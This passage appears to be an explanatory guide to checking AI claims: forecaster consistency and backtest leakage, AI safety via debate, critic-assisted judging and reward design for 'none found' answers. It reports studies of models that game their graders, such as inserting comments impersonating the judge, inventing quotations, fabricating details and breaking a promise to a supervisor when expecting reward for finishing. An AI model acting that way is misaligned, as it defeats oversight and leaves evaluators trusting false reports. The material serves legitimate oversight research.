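*Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) measures inconsistency by the largest profit a gambler could guarantee per dollar staked. In the rain example, that profit is 5 cents. This matches the smallest change that would make the forecasts consistent, which is to move each probability 5 points, to 55%. The measure can't show whether the forecaster was wrong about Saturday or about the weekend.

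In one study, 15 models forecast the next day's returns on shares, answering 14 overlapping questions per share, each in a separate session. The average profit guaranteed by betting against a model's inconsistent forecasts ranged from 0.2 cents per dollar for GPT-OSS-120B to 20 cents for Mistral Small 3.2. The more consistent models also tended to be more accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.91. But Brier scores differed by only about 10%, from 0.197 to 0.216, while the profit varied a hundredfold. Irrelevant details in the prompt could raise the profit tenfold, so an evaluator should word the questions consistently.

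### What consistency predicts about accuracy

Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, tested ten consistency rules on forecasters built from eight models. They then measured the correlation between how badly each forecaster broke a rule and its Brier score on resolved questions. A correlation of 1 would mean that the least consistent forecasters were reliably the least accurate.

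| Rule | Correlation, questions from forecasting sites | Correlation, questions made from news articles |
|---|---|---|
| The chance of A, times the chance of B if A happens, equals the chance of both | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| "A and B" is no likelier than A or B alone, and not too unlikely given both | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| A and "not A" add up to 100% | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| If A implies B, then B is at least as likely as A | 0.51 | 0.21 |
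| "A or B" is at least as likely as either, and no likelier than their sum | 0.14 | −0.24 |
| All ten rules together | 0.62 | 0.49 |

The two numbers in the rain example break the "A or B" rule, so at least one of them must be wrong. The error tells an evaluator almost nothing about the forecaster's general accuracy. Asking about conditional probabilities is a better way to compare forecasters.

Consistency correlates with accuracy partly because better models tend to be better at everything. The forecasters' scores on a general knowledge exam also correlated with their accuracy, at 0.55 and 0.38 on the two sets of questions. A forecaster can also pass several of the consistency rules by answering 50% to every question. When Paleka and colleagues adjusted GPT-4o mini's forecasts to obey a rule, they broke that rule less often but were not reliably more accurate.

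Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, reported better results in November. For each question, a model wrote related ones, such as the opposite event, the other possible outcomes, and stricter or looser versions. GPT-5.1 searched the web and forecast all of them. A smaller model, trained for the purpose, then read all the forecasts with their reasoning and revised them together. The table compares this method with other ways of repairing the same forecasts. A minus sign means an improvement.

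| Method | Change in Brier score | Change in violations of the rule that all outcomes add up to 100% |
|---|---|---|
| Trained model that reads the reasoning | −9.3% | −86% |
| Averaging ten runs of GPT-5.1 | −6.6% | −42% |
| Moving to the nearest consistent probabilities | −2.8% | −100% |
| A model without special training | +4.0% | −100% |

The last two methods removed every contradiction but improved accuracy little or not at all. Without access to the reasoning, the trained model improved the Brier score by only 2.7%. So an evaluator who finds a contradiction should go back to the evidence behind both forecasts instead of choosing a compromise between them. The method handles only a few kinds of relation and small groups of questions.

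### Live tests and backtests

A forecasting record means little if the forecaster could have known the outcomes. A live test prevents this by using questions about events that haven't happened yet, but the scores arrive only as the events resolve, and forecasters tested at different times answer different questions. A *backtest* uses questions set as of a past date, so the answers can be scored at once, but information from after that date can reach the forecaster. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes several ways this happens.

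The choice of test questions can reveal their answers. Suppose that in 2025 someone tests a system on a question from 2021 about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so if the question had been resolved by 2025, the answer had to be "no". Paleka and colleagues estimate that at least 3.8% of one published question set and 10% of another had this kind of flaw. Testers can avoid it by using only questions for which every possible answer could have been confirmed by the day of the test. Questions written from news reports have a related problem, because news covers what happened. One such question was whether police would find a body inside a trash can on a particular block in Detroit, which nobody would have thought to ask beforehand.

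Searches limited to pages from before a cutoff date can also reveal what happened after it. A search limited to January to September 2024 returned a page dated January that mentioned a Nobel Peace Prize announced in October. Even correctly dated pages can give away later events, because today's search engines rank them using information from after the cutoff. For example, searching for "jan 6" in pages from before 2020 brings up American politics, although the date had no such association until 2021.

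A model may also have seen the outcome in training, since published cutoff dates are only a rough guide. Li and colleagues treated questions that resolved on or after 30 June 2025 as new to the four Claude models, but the training data for three of them ran later, in one case to January 2026. The later data seems to have helped little, because the model with the earliest cutoff scored best. It is safer to use only questions that resolved after a model's release.

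Even without leaks, a forecasting system can get a top score by gambling. If half the questions depend on who wins one election, a system that treats one candidate's win as certain has an even chance of a very high score and will often beat a calibrated rival. Because those questions depend on the same result, they provide much less evidence than the same number of independent questions.

### FABENCH

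FABENCH is a backtest built to limit these leaks. Its 287 questions, on subjects from finance to weather, date from 1 July 2026, after the training cutoffs of the models tested. Agents could search about 20 million news pages captured before that day, and live web pages screened by another model. The screening model, which wasn't given the questions, withheld 16% of the pages. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that some questions came from writers who could see the outcomes.

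Scores use the *Brier Index*, which is 100 × (1 − √Brier score). A forecaster who always says 50% scores 50, and one who is always certain and right scores 100. Searching improved all eight models, and the news archive alone, which can't contain later information, produced about four-fifths of the gain. The best agent, built on GPT-6 Astra, scored 58.4, about the same as a perfectly calibrated forecaster who is 78% sure of every answer.

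On 76 of the questions, about a quarter, the models' average Brier score was worse than that of a constant 50% forecast, both with and without search. On 28 of these, no model beat 50%. Even good forecasters get some results like these, because unlikely things happen. A perfectly calibrated forecaster who always says 75% does worse than a constant 50% on a quarter of the questions but is still better overall. Cases in which every source was wrong in the same way are more worrying. For example, published forecasts had all overestimated one film's opening, and the agents dismissed the few dissenters.

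### Have AI systems caught up with the best human forecasters?

*Superforecasters* are people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. ForecastBench, a live test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares them with AI systems on two kinds of question. Dataset questions come from data series such as share prices, and market questions come from forecasting sites and prediction markets.

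In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute published *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The leading system, from the company Cassi AI, was statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters (p = 0.41), as were systems from xAI and Google DeepMind. A high p-value means only that the data didn't reveal a difference. Cassi AI's system also ranked above the superforecasters on market questions, a first for any AI system. The institute described the results as more consistent with parity than with AI being better, and warned that it had last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024.

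The Forecasting Research Institute adjusts scores for question difficulty because people and the latest models answered no questions in common. Its *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* explains that the adjustment is needed, but adjusting the scores makes the comparison indirect.

A week later, Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objected in *Not So Fast*. It said the human scores came from individuals who worked largely alone in July 2024 and barely updated their forecasts, while teams that discuss and update do better. It also suspected the AI systems of copying the market prices in their prompts. According to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*, GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices, and 26 of 122 matched the price exactly.

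In August, *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) analysed 423,396 resolved forecasts to find out who had added anything to the market price. Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than the price, and none did reliably better after correction for the number of tests. The two that came closest were Cassi's system (p = 0.004) and the superforecasters (p = 0.017), whom other people had singled out before the analysis. ForecastBench's own baseline models scored 51.5 on the Brier Index without the price and 68.1 with it, while copying the price would have scored 70.9.

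Dominus writes of the price that forecasters "were shown", but the significance test uses the price on the day forecasts were due, which is ten days newer than the one in the prompts. The newer price was more accurate, with a Brier score of 0.077 against 0.084, so the two leaders would both look better against the price they saw, and the analysis doesn't rule out that they beat it. The institute replied to Dominus that competing systems have tools, so the newer price is the right standard for them. In its July announcement, the institute had already offered a remedy for the complaint about the old human scores, a new round with superforecasters in autumn 2026.

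Other tests bear on both objections. FABENCH blocked prediction-market pages, and six of its eight agents still scored between 1.8 points below and 2.7 points above the market on 54 questions that Polymarket also covered. The sample is small, but it suggests that good agents don't need to copy the market. The forecasting site Metaculus provides fresh human forecasts. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reported in December that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI systems in the site's summer contest by 0.26 points per question, far too little to distinguish from chance (p = 0.935). In the second quarter of 2025 the gap had been 20 points. Four of the ten professionals still individually beat every AI system.

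Parity on short-range, yes-or-no questions is therefore a reasonable conclusion. When a market covers the question, the evaluator should compare the AI's forecast with the market price and look for a reason behind any difference. A forecast that matches the price adds little information.

### When the record doesn't carry over

A good record on questions that resolve within months may not extend to other kinds of question. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems about a year earlier on conditional questions, such as how an election result would affect the chance of a crash, and that the systems did significantly worse on these than on ordinary questions. Questions about cause are even harder to score, because nobody sees what would have happened otherwise. The institute is trying out causal questions in a computer strategy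 game, where it can reload a saved position and change one thing.

Forecasters' accuracy on short-range questions may not show whose forecasts of distant events to trust. In 2022, 169 superforecasters and subject experts forecast long-term risks to humanity. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found the two groups about equally accurate on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025, so those results give no reason to prefer either group's long-term forecasts.

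An evaluator can get earlier evidence by asking for intermediate forecasts. Suppose the Norland forecaster gives an 80% chance that pollution falls in 2027, an 80% chance of meeting the limit if it falls, and a 30% chance if it doesn't. These are consistent with the original 70% forecast, since 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.70. When the 2027 reading arrives, the forecast should move to about 80% or 30% unless other news justifies a different figure, and the evaluator can check whether it does.

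Forecasters with good records on other subjects have done poorly on AI progress. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared several groups' forecasts with 18 months of events. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts underestimated it less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, as most events they expected within six months took between six and 18 months. Todd also underestimated progress in a March 2025 article that projected what AI systems would be able to do by the end of 2026 if existing trends continued.

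A review like this shows which way to adjust a group's next forecast, which checking a single forecast can't do. But it covers only one period of unusually fast progress. When progress speeds up, forecasts of test scores, revenue and research results all miss in the same direction, so the many misses amount to only a few independent observations. Todd also picked the forecasts after seeing the results. Company leaders have reasons to be optimistic in any period, and their forecasts might be far off in a slower one.

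### Scoring forecasters by how well they agree

Some questions never resolve, such as how many people would have died under a policy that nobody adopted. *Reciprocal scoring* replaces the missing outcome with other forecasters' judgement. The organiser divides informed forecasters into two groups that can't communicate, and asks each person to predict the other group's median forecast. If everyone expects the other group to weigh the evidence carefully, the best way to predict its answer is to weigh it carefully too.

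In a *self-resolving market*, forecasters take turns to state a probability, each after seeing the earlier ones, and the market closes at a random point. The organiser pays each of them for moving the probability towards where it ended. One version uses the log score. If a forecaster moves the probability from p to p′ and the final value is r, the payment is

r × ln(p′ / p) + (1 − r) × ln((1 − p′) / (1 − p))

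A prediction market can score forecasts before the outcome is known by comparing them with the market's final probability. That probability is a reasonable substitute for the actual outcome because the forecasters who set it have seen everyone else's forecasts. For example, a forecaster who moves the market from 50% to 60% earns 0.061 if it ends at 70% and loses 0.020 if it ends back at 50%. The last few forecasters get a flat fee because few or no forecasters come after them.

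Both methods can penalize someone who knows more than the others. Suppose one forecaster learns privately that the Norland ministry will tighten its limit, and now puts the forecast's probability at 20% while expecting everyone else to say 70%. If the score is the squared distance from the other group's median, an honest 20% gets a penalty of 0.25 and a dishonest 70% gets none. If forecasts were scored on the outcome, the honest one would have the better expected Brier score, 0.16 against 0.41. A self-resolving market penalizes the forecaster less, but only if they can convince later participants that the news is true.

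Forecasters can also agree for reasons unrelated to the truth. They may all settle on 50% or on a published market price, and two copies of one AI model will agree because they make the same mistakes. Two panels of superforecasters asked about AI progress in early 2025 would probably have agreed closely, scored well for it and been wrong. The organiser should use groups with different training and sources, and also give them some questions whose outcomes will become known. If the people who best predict the other group's forecasts are no more accurate than the others on those questions, their agreement on the remaining questions is weak evidence.

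## Having a second AI system contest the claim

Forecasters who earn money by agreeing with each other may all make the same mistake. An evaluator can instead reward a second AI system, the *rival*, for proving the first one wrong.

A second AI system helps most with claims of absence. Suppose the first system states that none of fifty accident reports mentions a faulty valve. The evaluator would have to read all fifty to confirm it. But if the second system quotes a sentence from report 44 that mentions a faulty valve, the evaluator can check that sentence in a minute.

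If the rival finds no evidence against the claim, the evaluator has only a failed search. How much that search supports the claim depends on the rival's sensitivity, meaning how often it finds such evidence when it exists. Sensitivity will be low if the rival can't open all the reports, or if it gets the same reward whatever it finds. The evaluator can measure sensitivity by giving the rival some summaries that the evaluator knows make false claims of absence.

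### How debate works

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training AI systems through such contests. In a *debate*, two systems answer the same question and take turns making short statements, and a human judge then decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. One side's gain is the other's loss, so each benefits from exposing the other's errors. The scheme works only if lying is harder than refuting a lie, which Irving and colleagues say experiments have to test.

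"AI safety via debate" gives the example of two systems debating where a judge should go on holiday. One recommends Alaska and the other Bali. The judge prefers Bali until the first system points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time. The second replies that an express service takes only two weeks. A judge who stopped as soon as the answer seemed obvious would have missed the passport problem, so the debate continues until one side has nothing left that might change the judge's mind. The judge sees only one chain of replies out of all the possible arguments, but that chain is good evidence about the rest if both sides chose their best points.

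Debate can also settle a count that is too long for the judge to make. There are 168 prime numbers up to 1,000. Suppose a system claims there are 169. It must give a count for each half of the range, and the two counts must add up to 169, so at least one is wrong. The rival identifies a wrong count, and the system splits that half in the same way. After ten rounds one number is left, and the judge checks whether it is prime. A range a billion times as long would take about thirty more rounds.

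Irving and colleagues worked out what debate could settle in theory if the judge were a simple program and the debaters played perfectly. With only one AI, the judge can settle claims of the form "there is an x that passes this check" by checking the x that the AI offers. Adding a rival extends this to "there is an x that no reply can defeat", which contains a claim of absence, and each further turn adds another layer of reply. With enough turns, the judge can settle any question that a computer could answer with a reasonable amount of memory, however long the computer would take. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) adds that the number of places in the transcript that the judge has to read grows only with the logarithm of the question's length.

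"AI Safety via Debate" reports one experiment, which used images of handwritten digits. Two programs took turns revealing pixels to a weak classifier, which identified the digit from six pixels 88.9% of the time, up from 59.4% without debate. Neither program could lie about a pixel. A debate about documents needs the same protection, which verified quotations provide.

### Narrowing a summary to one passage

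Suppose a summary states that 31 of the 50 accident reports name poor training as a cause, and a rival disputes the count. The writer has to list the 31 reports, and the rival replies that report 44 doesn't belong. The writer quotes a sentence from that report saying the operator had not finished a refresher course, and a program confirms the quotation. The rival then quotes the next sentence, where the investigators conclude that the unfinished course played no part in the accident. Unless the writer can find a passage that contradicts this, the evaluator has learned from two sentences that the count is wrong.

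The evaluator has not learned that training was a minor cause. "Most reports blame poor training" would still be true if five of the 31 were wrong, and would be false only if a sixth were wrong too. So the evaluator should decide at the start exactly which claim is in dispute.

A writer can also evade a challenge by being vague. Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update*, ran debates between people and found that dishonest debaters made ambiguous statements, then chose the meaning that suited them once they knew which point their rival was attacking. For AI debaters, they propose saving a copy of the system as it was when it made the statement. The rival can ask the copy what the statement meant, and the answer can't be adjusted to suit the dispute because the copy was saved before the rival's attack.

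### Flaws that neither side can find

Barnes and Christiano also found that, in debates about physics, a dishonest debater could often build a long argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. They call this an *obfuscated argument*, and they could not fix the problem. Both debaters may know the conclusion is false without either knowing which step is wrong.

To build a misleading argument for a wrong answer, a debater picks a related claim that would probably be true if the answer were right, but otherwise has about an even chance of being true. The debater argues that this claim supports the answer, then repeats the process many times. Some of the claims will almost certainly be false, but the debater doesn't need to know which.

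Barnes and Christiano illustrate the problem with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number. Quick tests show that it is not prime, but nobody has found its factors. A dishonest debater who says it is prime can argue that it has no prime factor below some number X and none above X. One of these statements must be false, but anyone who could reliably identify the false one could also find the factors. The honest debater can only insist that there is an error somewhere, and a dishonest debater can say the same about a long argument that is correct.

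"This argument has no flaw" is another claim of absence. If one of 1,000 steps is wrong and the rival can only pick a step at random, it has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding the error, so the judge learns almost nothing if the rival finds nothing.

In the RSA-2048 case, the judge can treat a rival's silence as good evidence for the proof behind a test for primes, where errors should be fairly easy to find, but as poor evidence for the claim about factors, which are hard to find. Barnes and Christiano doubt that judges can usually make this distinction, because their dishonest physics arguments looked much like honest ones. They conclude that a judge can trust an argument only if it is small enough for a random search to find a single flaw, or robust enough that it is wrong only if it has many flaws.

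### Debates that reject fragile arguments

One reply is to make the writer set out the whole argument in steps that a person could judge. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) shows that an honest debater can then win without much more computing than it takes to solve the problem. For example, the human reads only a fixed number of sentences from a legal contract, however long it is. But for a large program, the writer would have to document how and why every part works.

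In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025), the writer splits its claim into smaller ones, and the rival's job is instead to estimate the probability that each is true. The writer must then pick one of these probabilities and say whether it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that point. A rival that suspects a hidden flaw can give low probabilities, and if the writer can't locate the flaw either, it can't show which probability is wrong. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that, on average over many questions, the rival can do this with not much more computing than the writer uses.

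Some sound arguments also lose, because the writer needs an argument that holds up when the rival doubts each part a little, such as the case for a program with many overlapping tests. If a true claim has only fragile arguments, the judge rejects it. The July 2026 version of the paper corrects an error in the main theorem caused by how the first version defined this robustness.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) simplified the method. The writer lists smaller claims and marks each true or false, under a rule agreed beforehand, such as "the claim holds if most published papers support it". The rival can win immediately by showing that just a few errors in the list would be enough to overturn the conclusion. Otherwise it picks an item at random, with suitable weights, and the debate moves to that item.

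Suppose the writer says that two thirds of the papers support a claim when no more than half do. At least a quarter of the papers it counted as supporting the claim must then be miscounted, so the rival can pick one of them at random and find an error at least one time in four, without knowing where the errors are. If the writer had counted 50 of 99 papers as supporting the claim, a single error would reverse the majority, and the rival would win for that reason alone.

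Li and colleagues measure fragility with a number ρ. If the claim is false, the rival has at least a 1/ρ chance of picking a false item. For the accident reports, ρ has these values.

| Claim about the fifty reports | Errors needed to overturn it | ρ | Chance that one pick finds an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Most blame poor training", with 31 listed | 6 | 5.2 | 19% |
| "Most blame poor training", with 26 listed | 1 | 26 | 3.8% |
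| "None mentions a faulty valve" | 1 | 50 | 2% |

When items split into further items, the chances multiply, so d rounds catch a false claim with probability at least 1/ρ^d. With ρ = 4 and three rounds, that is 1 in 64, so 191 repetitions would catch a false claim at least 95% of the time. If each claim split into 99 at every round, checking everything would take nearly a million judgements.

Claims of absence are the worst case, because a single document can refute them. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can work with far fewer than ρ^d judgements if asking the judge is the only way to learn about an item. A rival with no other source of information would have to go through most of the fifty reports to find the valve, much as an auditor has to read most of an excluded pool to rule out a single missed document. The limit does not apply to a rival that can search for the word "valve",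 because it knows something about where to look.

The theory also defines the judge's answers as correct, so it doesn't account for a judge who is tired or easily persuaded. Li and colleagues think that getting past their limit would require knowing more about how the judge decides, something like being able to read the code behind human judgement, and they find that implausible.

### Claims about data, tested on a small sample

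Sometimes random checks can replace the rival system. *Interactive Proofs for Verifying Machine Learning* (Goldwasser, Rothblum and colleagues, 2020) considers a customer who buys a prediction rule from a company with far more data. The company claims that the rule is nearly as accurate as any rule of its type could be. The customer doesn't trust the company but can draw a small random sample from the same population.

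The customer can easily estimate how often the rule is wrong with a spot-check. Judging whether a 15% error rate is good is harder because it depends on whether a better rule exists, and saying that none does is a claim of absence about every rule of that type. The company can help by sending evidence that the customer can test.

Suppose the rule predicts an illness when a blood reading is at or above a cutoff, and the company says that every cutoff gets at least 10% of patients wrong. Its evidence is that 10% of patients are ill with a reading below 50, and another 10% are healthy with a reading above 60. Any cutoff of 50 or more misses everyone in the first group, and any cutoff of 60 or less wrongly flags everyone in the second. Every cutoff does at least one of these, so the customer can check the claim by estimating just those two percentages. If the company's own cutoff is wrong for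 12% of patients, no other cutoff can beat it by more than two percentage points.

For a more complicated family of rules with many cutoffs, this kind of help cuts the sample the customer needs to roughly the square root of what they would need to measure the best possible accuracy without help. Goldwasser and colleagues also found a family of rules for which checking takes about as much data as learning the rule from scratch. They suggest using such methods to check some scientific studies with less data than a full replication needs.

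People make mistakes in checking, which limits how many checks are worth making. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, give the example of an organiser who tests an AI system's claim that a conference schedule has no conflicts. If the schedule has J requirements and one is broken, checking one at random finds the problem with probability 1/J. More checks improve those odds, but each one is another chance for the organiser to fail a sound schedule by mistake. If the organiser wrongly fails 1% of the requirements that are met, a perfect schedule with 40 requirements passes a complete check only 67% of the time. The organiser should therefore recheck any failed requirement before rejecting the schedule.

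### When a critic helps a weaker judge

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, May 2026) tested whether a critic helps a weaker AI judge label answers as right or wrong. A developer could use these labels in training. One model answered 976 programming problems or 120 logic puzzles. A second copy of the model acted as the critic and said whether it agreed with the answer and why. In the comparison condition, the model defended its answer without a critic. The judge's score averages how well it recognises right answers and how well it recognises wrong ones.

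| Model and weaker judge | Task | Change in the judge's score with a critic | Judge did its own checking, without critic | Judge did its own checking, with critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | +14.0 points | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 points | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 points | 100% | 100% |
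| GPT-OSS-120B, GPT-OSS-20B | Programming | +1.4 points (could be chance) | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 points (could be chance) | 67% | 53% |

The critic helped when it was better than the judge at spotting wrong answers and when the judge tested its objections. The two judges that gained nothing tended to summarise what the critic said, and their critics were no better than them at spotting wrong answers. This explanation is plausible but unproven, because there were only five pairs. The first gain also shrank to 7.3 points when Elasky and colleagues simplified the judge's instructions.

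Where critics helped, judges accepted wrong answers 7 to 10 percentage points less often. Further rounds of argument brought no more improvement, so one independent critique may be enough for labelling answers. The team did not train a model on the labels.

### Training with a critic

A judge's mistakes matter more in training, because the model learns whatever wins the judge's approval. Learning to exploit those mistakes is called *reward hacking*. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (August 2026), Kenton, Janzer and colleagues trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on mathematics problems, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge. They used the correct answers only to measure progress.

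Without a critic, the model's rewards kept rising while its accuracy eventually fell. It learned to insert comments impersonating the judge, and about 90% of its answers contained them by the time training was 30% complete. When the same model also played the critic, the judge stayed about as accurate for much longer. The model's accuracy peaked at 72.6% without the critic, 74.7% with it, and 77.3% when an answer key replaced the judge, so the critic closed 45% of the gap between the first and last figures. The more useful result is that accuracy with the critic held steady after its peak, because a developer without an answer key would not know when to stop training.

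In early trials without a word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time, because the judge favoured long answers. Kenton and colleagues had to cap critiques at 50 to 150 words. The critic also stopped conceding, even when instructed to confirm correct solutions, because conceding lost it reward. An objection from a critic trained this way is therefore weak evidence of an error until somebody checks it.

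When the team weakened the judge, the critic routinely made up quotations, and the judge often believed them. Giving the model a second turn to rebut the critic offset much of the judge's weakness. A program that compares quotations with the original would stop invented ones, but not the critic's habit of quibbling over how a problem was worded. Final answers in mathematics are either right or wrong, and the judge may be easier to mislead on questions without a clear answer.

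### Eighty agents and one test

A second system that shares the first one's assumptions may confirm its mistakes. *Refute-or-Promote* (Agarwal, 2026) describes a campaign in which more than 80 AI agents looked for flaws in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. They reported one that would let an attacker decrypt messages by sending altered copies and comparing the program's responses. All ten agents assigned to review this mistaken finding endorsed it.

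Another agent, which had not seen the discussion, then compiled OpenSSL and ran three test cases. The responses that the attacker would have to tell apart were identical, so the flaw did not exist. The other agents had all assumed that an altered message with valid formatting would yield the real key. Such a message yields a wrong key, which fails a later check just as a badly formatted message does.

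Agarwal afterwards required a practical test before reporting any security flaw. Some agents argue for a finding and others try to refute it. Some of the refuters see only the claim, so the first agents' reasoning can't influence them. A model from a different company then reviews the remaining findings. Across seven targets, the process rejected about 79% of roughly 171 candidates, and four of the remaining flaws received official vulnerability numbers.

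The reviewers also unanimously rejected a real flaw in lcms2, a library that manages colours in images, because triggering it seemed to take 174 megabytes of data. An agent with a different task found a way to trigger it with 4.8 kilobytes. Agarwal did not measure how many other real flaws the process rejected. One person ran the campaign and changed the method along the way, so we can't tell from the results which safeguards mattered. But the OpenSSL case shows that when reviewers reason alike, one test can be better evidence than ten endorsements.

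### True evidence that misleads

A debate can reach the right verdict and still leave the evaluator with a false belief. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, point out that debaters can still choose which true evidence to present, how to frame it and in what order. They analysed a version of debate in which one side states a probability at each step and loses only if a challenged figure is wrong by more than a set margin. That debater can shift every figure slightly in one direction without losing. With each round, the judge can infer more from these shifts about an unrelated question.

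Suppose two systems debate whether the valve failed in report 44. One supports each true statement about the valve with a quotation that also mentions budget cuts. The evaluator correctly decides that the valve failed, but also comes to believe that the cuts caused the accident. Neither system claimed this, so the other system had no reason to dispute it.

Barnes and Christiano address misleading implications by adding a question to each round about whether the statements made so far, taken together, support the answer. The rival can then object to a false impression about the question under debate, but not to one about something else. Holland and colleagues propose checking for figures that lean the same way over several rounds, which makes it harder, but not impossible, to mislead the evaluator this way and takes the evaluator more work. If an evaluator comes to believe something about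 budget cuts during a debate about a valve, they should write that belief down as a new claim and have a rival contest it too.

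## Setting rewards and audits for claims that are rarely checked

Having a rival contest a claim takes time and computing, so a developer who trains a model on many thousands of answers can check only a few closely. A person or another model quickly judges the rest to set their rewards. The reward for answering "none found" therefore affects how far anyone can trust that answer from the model later.

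### Three ways to grade "none found"

Suppose a system has to report whether any of fifty accident reports mentions a faulty valve. There is a 30% chance that one does. A careful search would find an existing mention 80% of the time, and takes effort equivalent to losing 1 point. A quotation that shows the faulty valve always earns 3 points, because graders can check it. The reward for an answer without a quotation depends on the graders.

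- Some judge by appearance. They give 3 points for a confident "none found" and 1 for a hedge such as "some reports may mention valve problems".
- Some ignore what they can't check, and give both answers 0.
- Some punish every miss. They give 3 points for a true "none found", take away 100 for a false one and give 1 for a hedge, which can't be wrong.

The table shows the average points for each choice, after subtracting the effort.

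| What the system does | Graders judge by appearance | Graders ignore the claim | Graders punish every miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searches carefully and reports the result | 2.0 | −0.3 | −4.2 |
| Writes "none found" without searching | 3.0 | 0 | −27.9 |
| Hedges without searching | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Leaves the subject out | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Graders can judge a claim of "none found" by how it looks, ignore it, or heavily penalize every miss, but none of these three ways gives a careful search the best score. If they judge by appearance, the system can get credit for "none found" with little searching. If they ignore the claim, it takes up space and earns nothing, so the system learns to leave it out, and readers can't tell whether anyone looked. If they penalize every miss heavily, the system hedges.

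A milder penalty would fix the last rule. In this example, any penalty between about 1.2 and 13.7 points makes the careful search the best choice. This range assumes graders learn of every miss, but in practice they learn of few.

### What models learn from their graders

In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) trained small models against two reward models, programs that score answers in place of people. Neither checked facts. One gave higher scores to confident details, and the other to displays of diligence, such as explaining how to look something up. The team then asked the trained models about some 300 things that don't exist, including studies, laws and towns.

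Models trained on the first reward model invented details in 97% to 100% of cases. Those trained on the second did so in 17% and 30%, but they left 67% and 98% of ordinary factual questions unanswered, up from 10% and 21% before training. The models did not become more likely to agree with a user's wrong suggestion, because neither reward model gave extra reward for it. The models had fewer than two billion parameters, so these rates are weak evidence about leading systems, but inventing details and leaving questions unanswered correspond to the low-effort answer and the hedge in the table.

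Public tests create a similar incentive. Most give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for both a wrong answer and "I don't know". Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) prove in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that abstaining never gives the best expected score on such a test, however unsure the model is. Nine of the ten popular tests they examined used right-or-wrong grading. Letting a model search doesn't remove the incentive, because when the search fails, guessing still scores better on average than saying "I don't know".

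Their remedy is to state a confidence target t in the question and deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. An answer with probability p of being right then has an expected score of p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t), which is positive only if p is greater than t. With a target of 90%, a wrong answer loses 9 points.

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026) tested stated scoring rules on four leading models. Each model answered 4,326 factual questions twice and abstained when its two answers disagreed. This reduced errors but also lowered every model's accuracy (Gemini 3 Pro's fell from 71% to 61%), so a developer judging by accuracy would reject the method. When the questions stated a rule equivalent to losing 1 point for an error, the method raised all four scores, Gemini's from 0.46 to 0.55. With penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four models scored below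 zero without the method, so they would have done better by never answering. The experiment shows which method a test favours, but not what training under such a rule would do.

Training can also make a model sensitive to the grader itself. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run without safety training. They fine-tuned copies of each version on invented documents, teaching some that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and others the reverse. In the test, the model promised a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, then had to choose between keeping that promise and completing the task.

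A version from late in training broke the promise 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing, and 9% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. The gap also widened in a second test, on falsifying reports. Both tests used implanted beliefs in unreleased versions of one model, but the results suggest that a model may be honest about its searches only when it expects a grader to reward honesty.

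The well-known older evidence that models learn to persuade human raters is weaker than it first appeared. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, reported that when a model was trained on human preferences or a stand-in for them, people approved its answers 6 to 14 points more often, while correctness barely rose. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found that major bugs in the code had made the training unrealistic and easy to exploit. When they corrected one of the experiments, they found no support for the original claim. They don't dispute that training on approval gives a model an incentive to mislead.

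### How large the penalty must be

Suppose a system writes "searched and found nothing" without searching, which saves effort worth g. An auditor examines the claim with probability q and, having done so, detects the missing search with probability d. The penalty is L. Skipping the search gains g and costs q × d × L on average, so honest work pays when

q × d × L ≥ g

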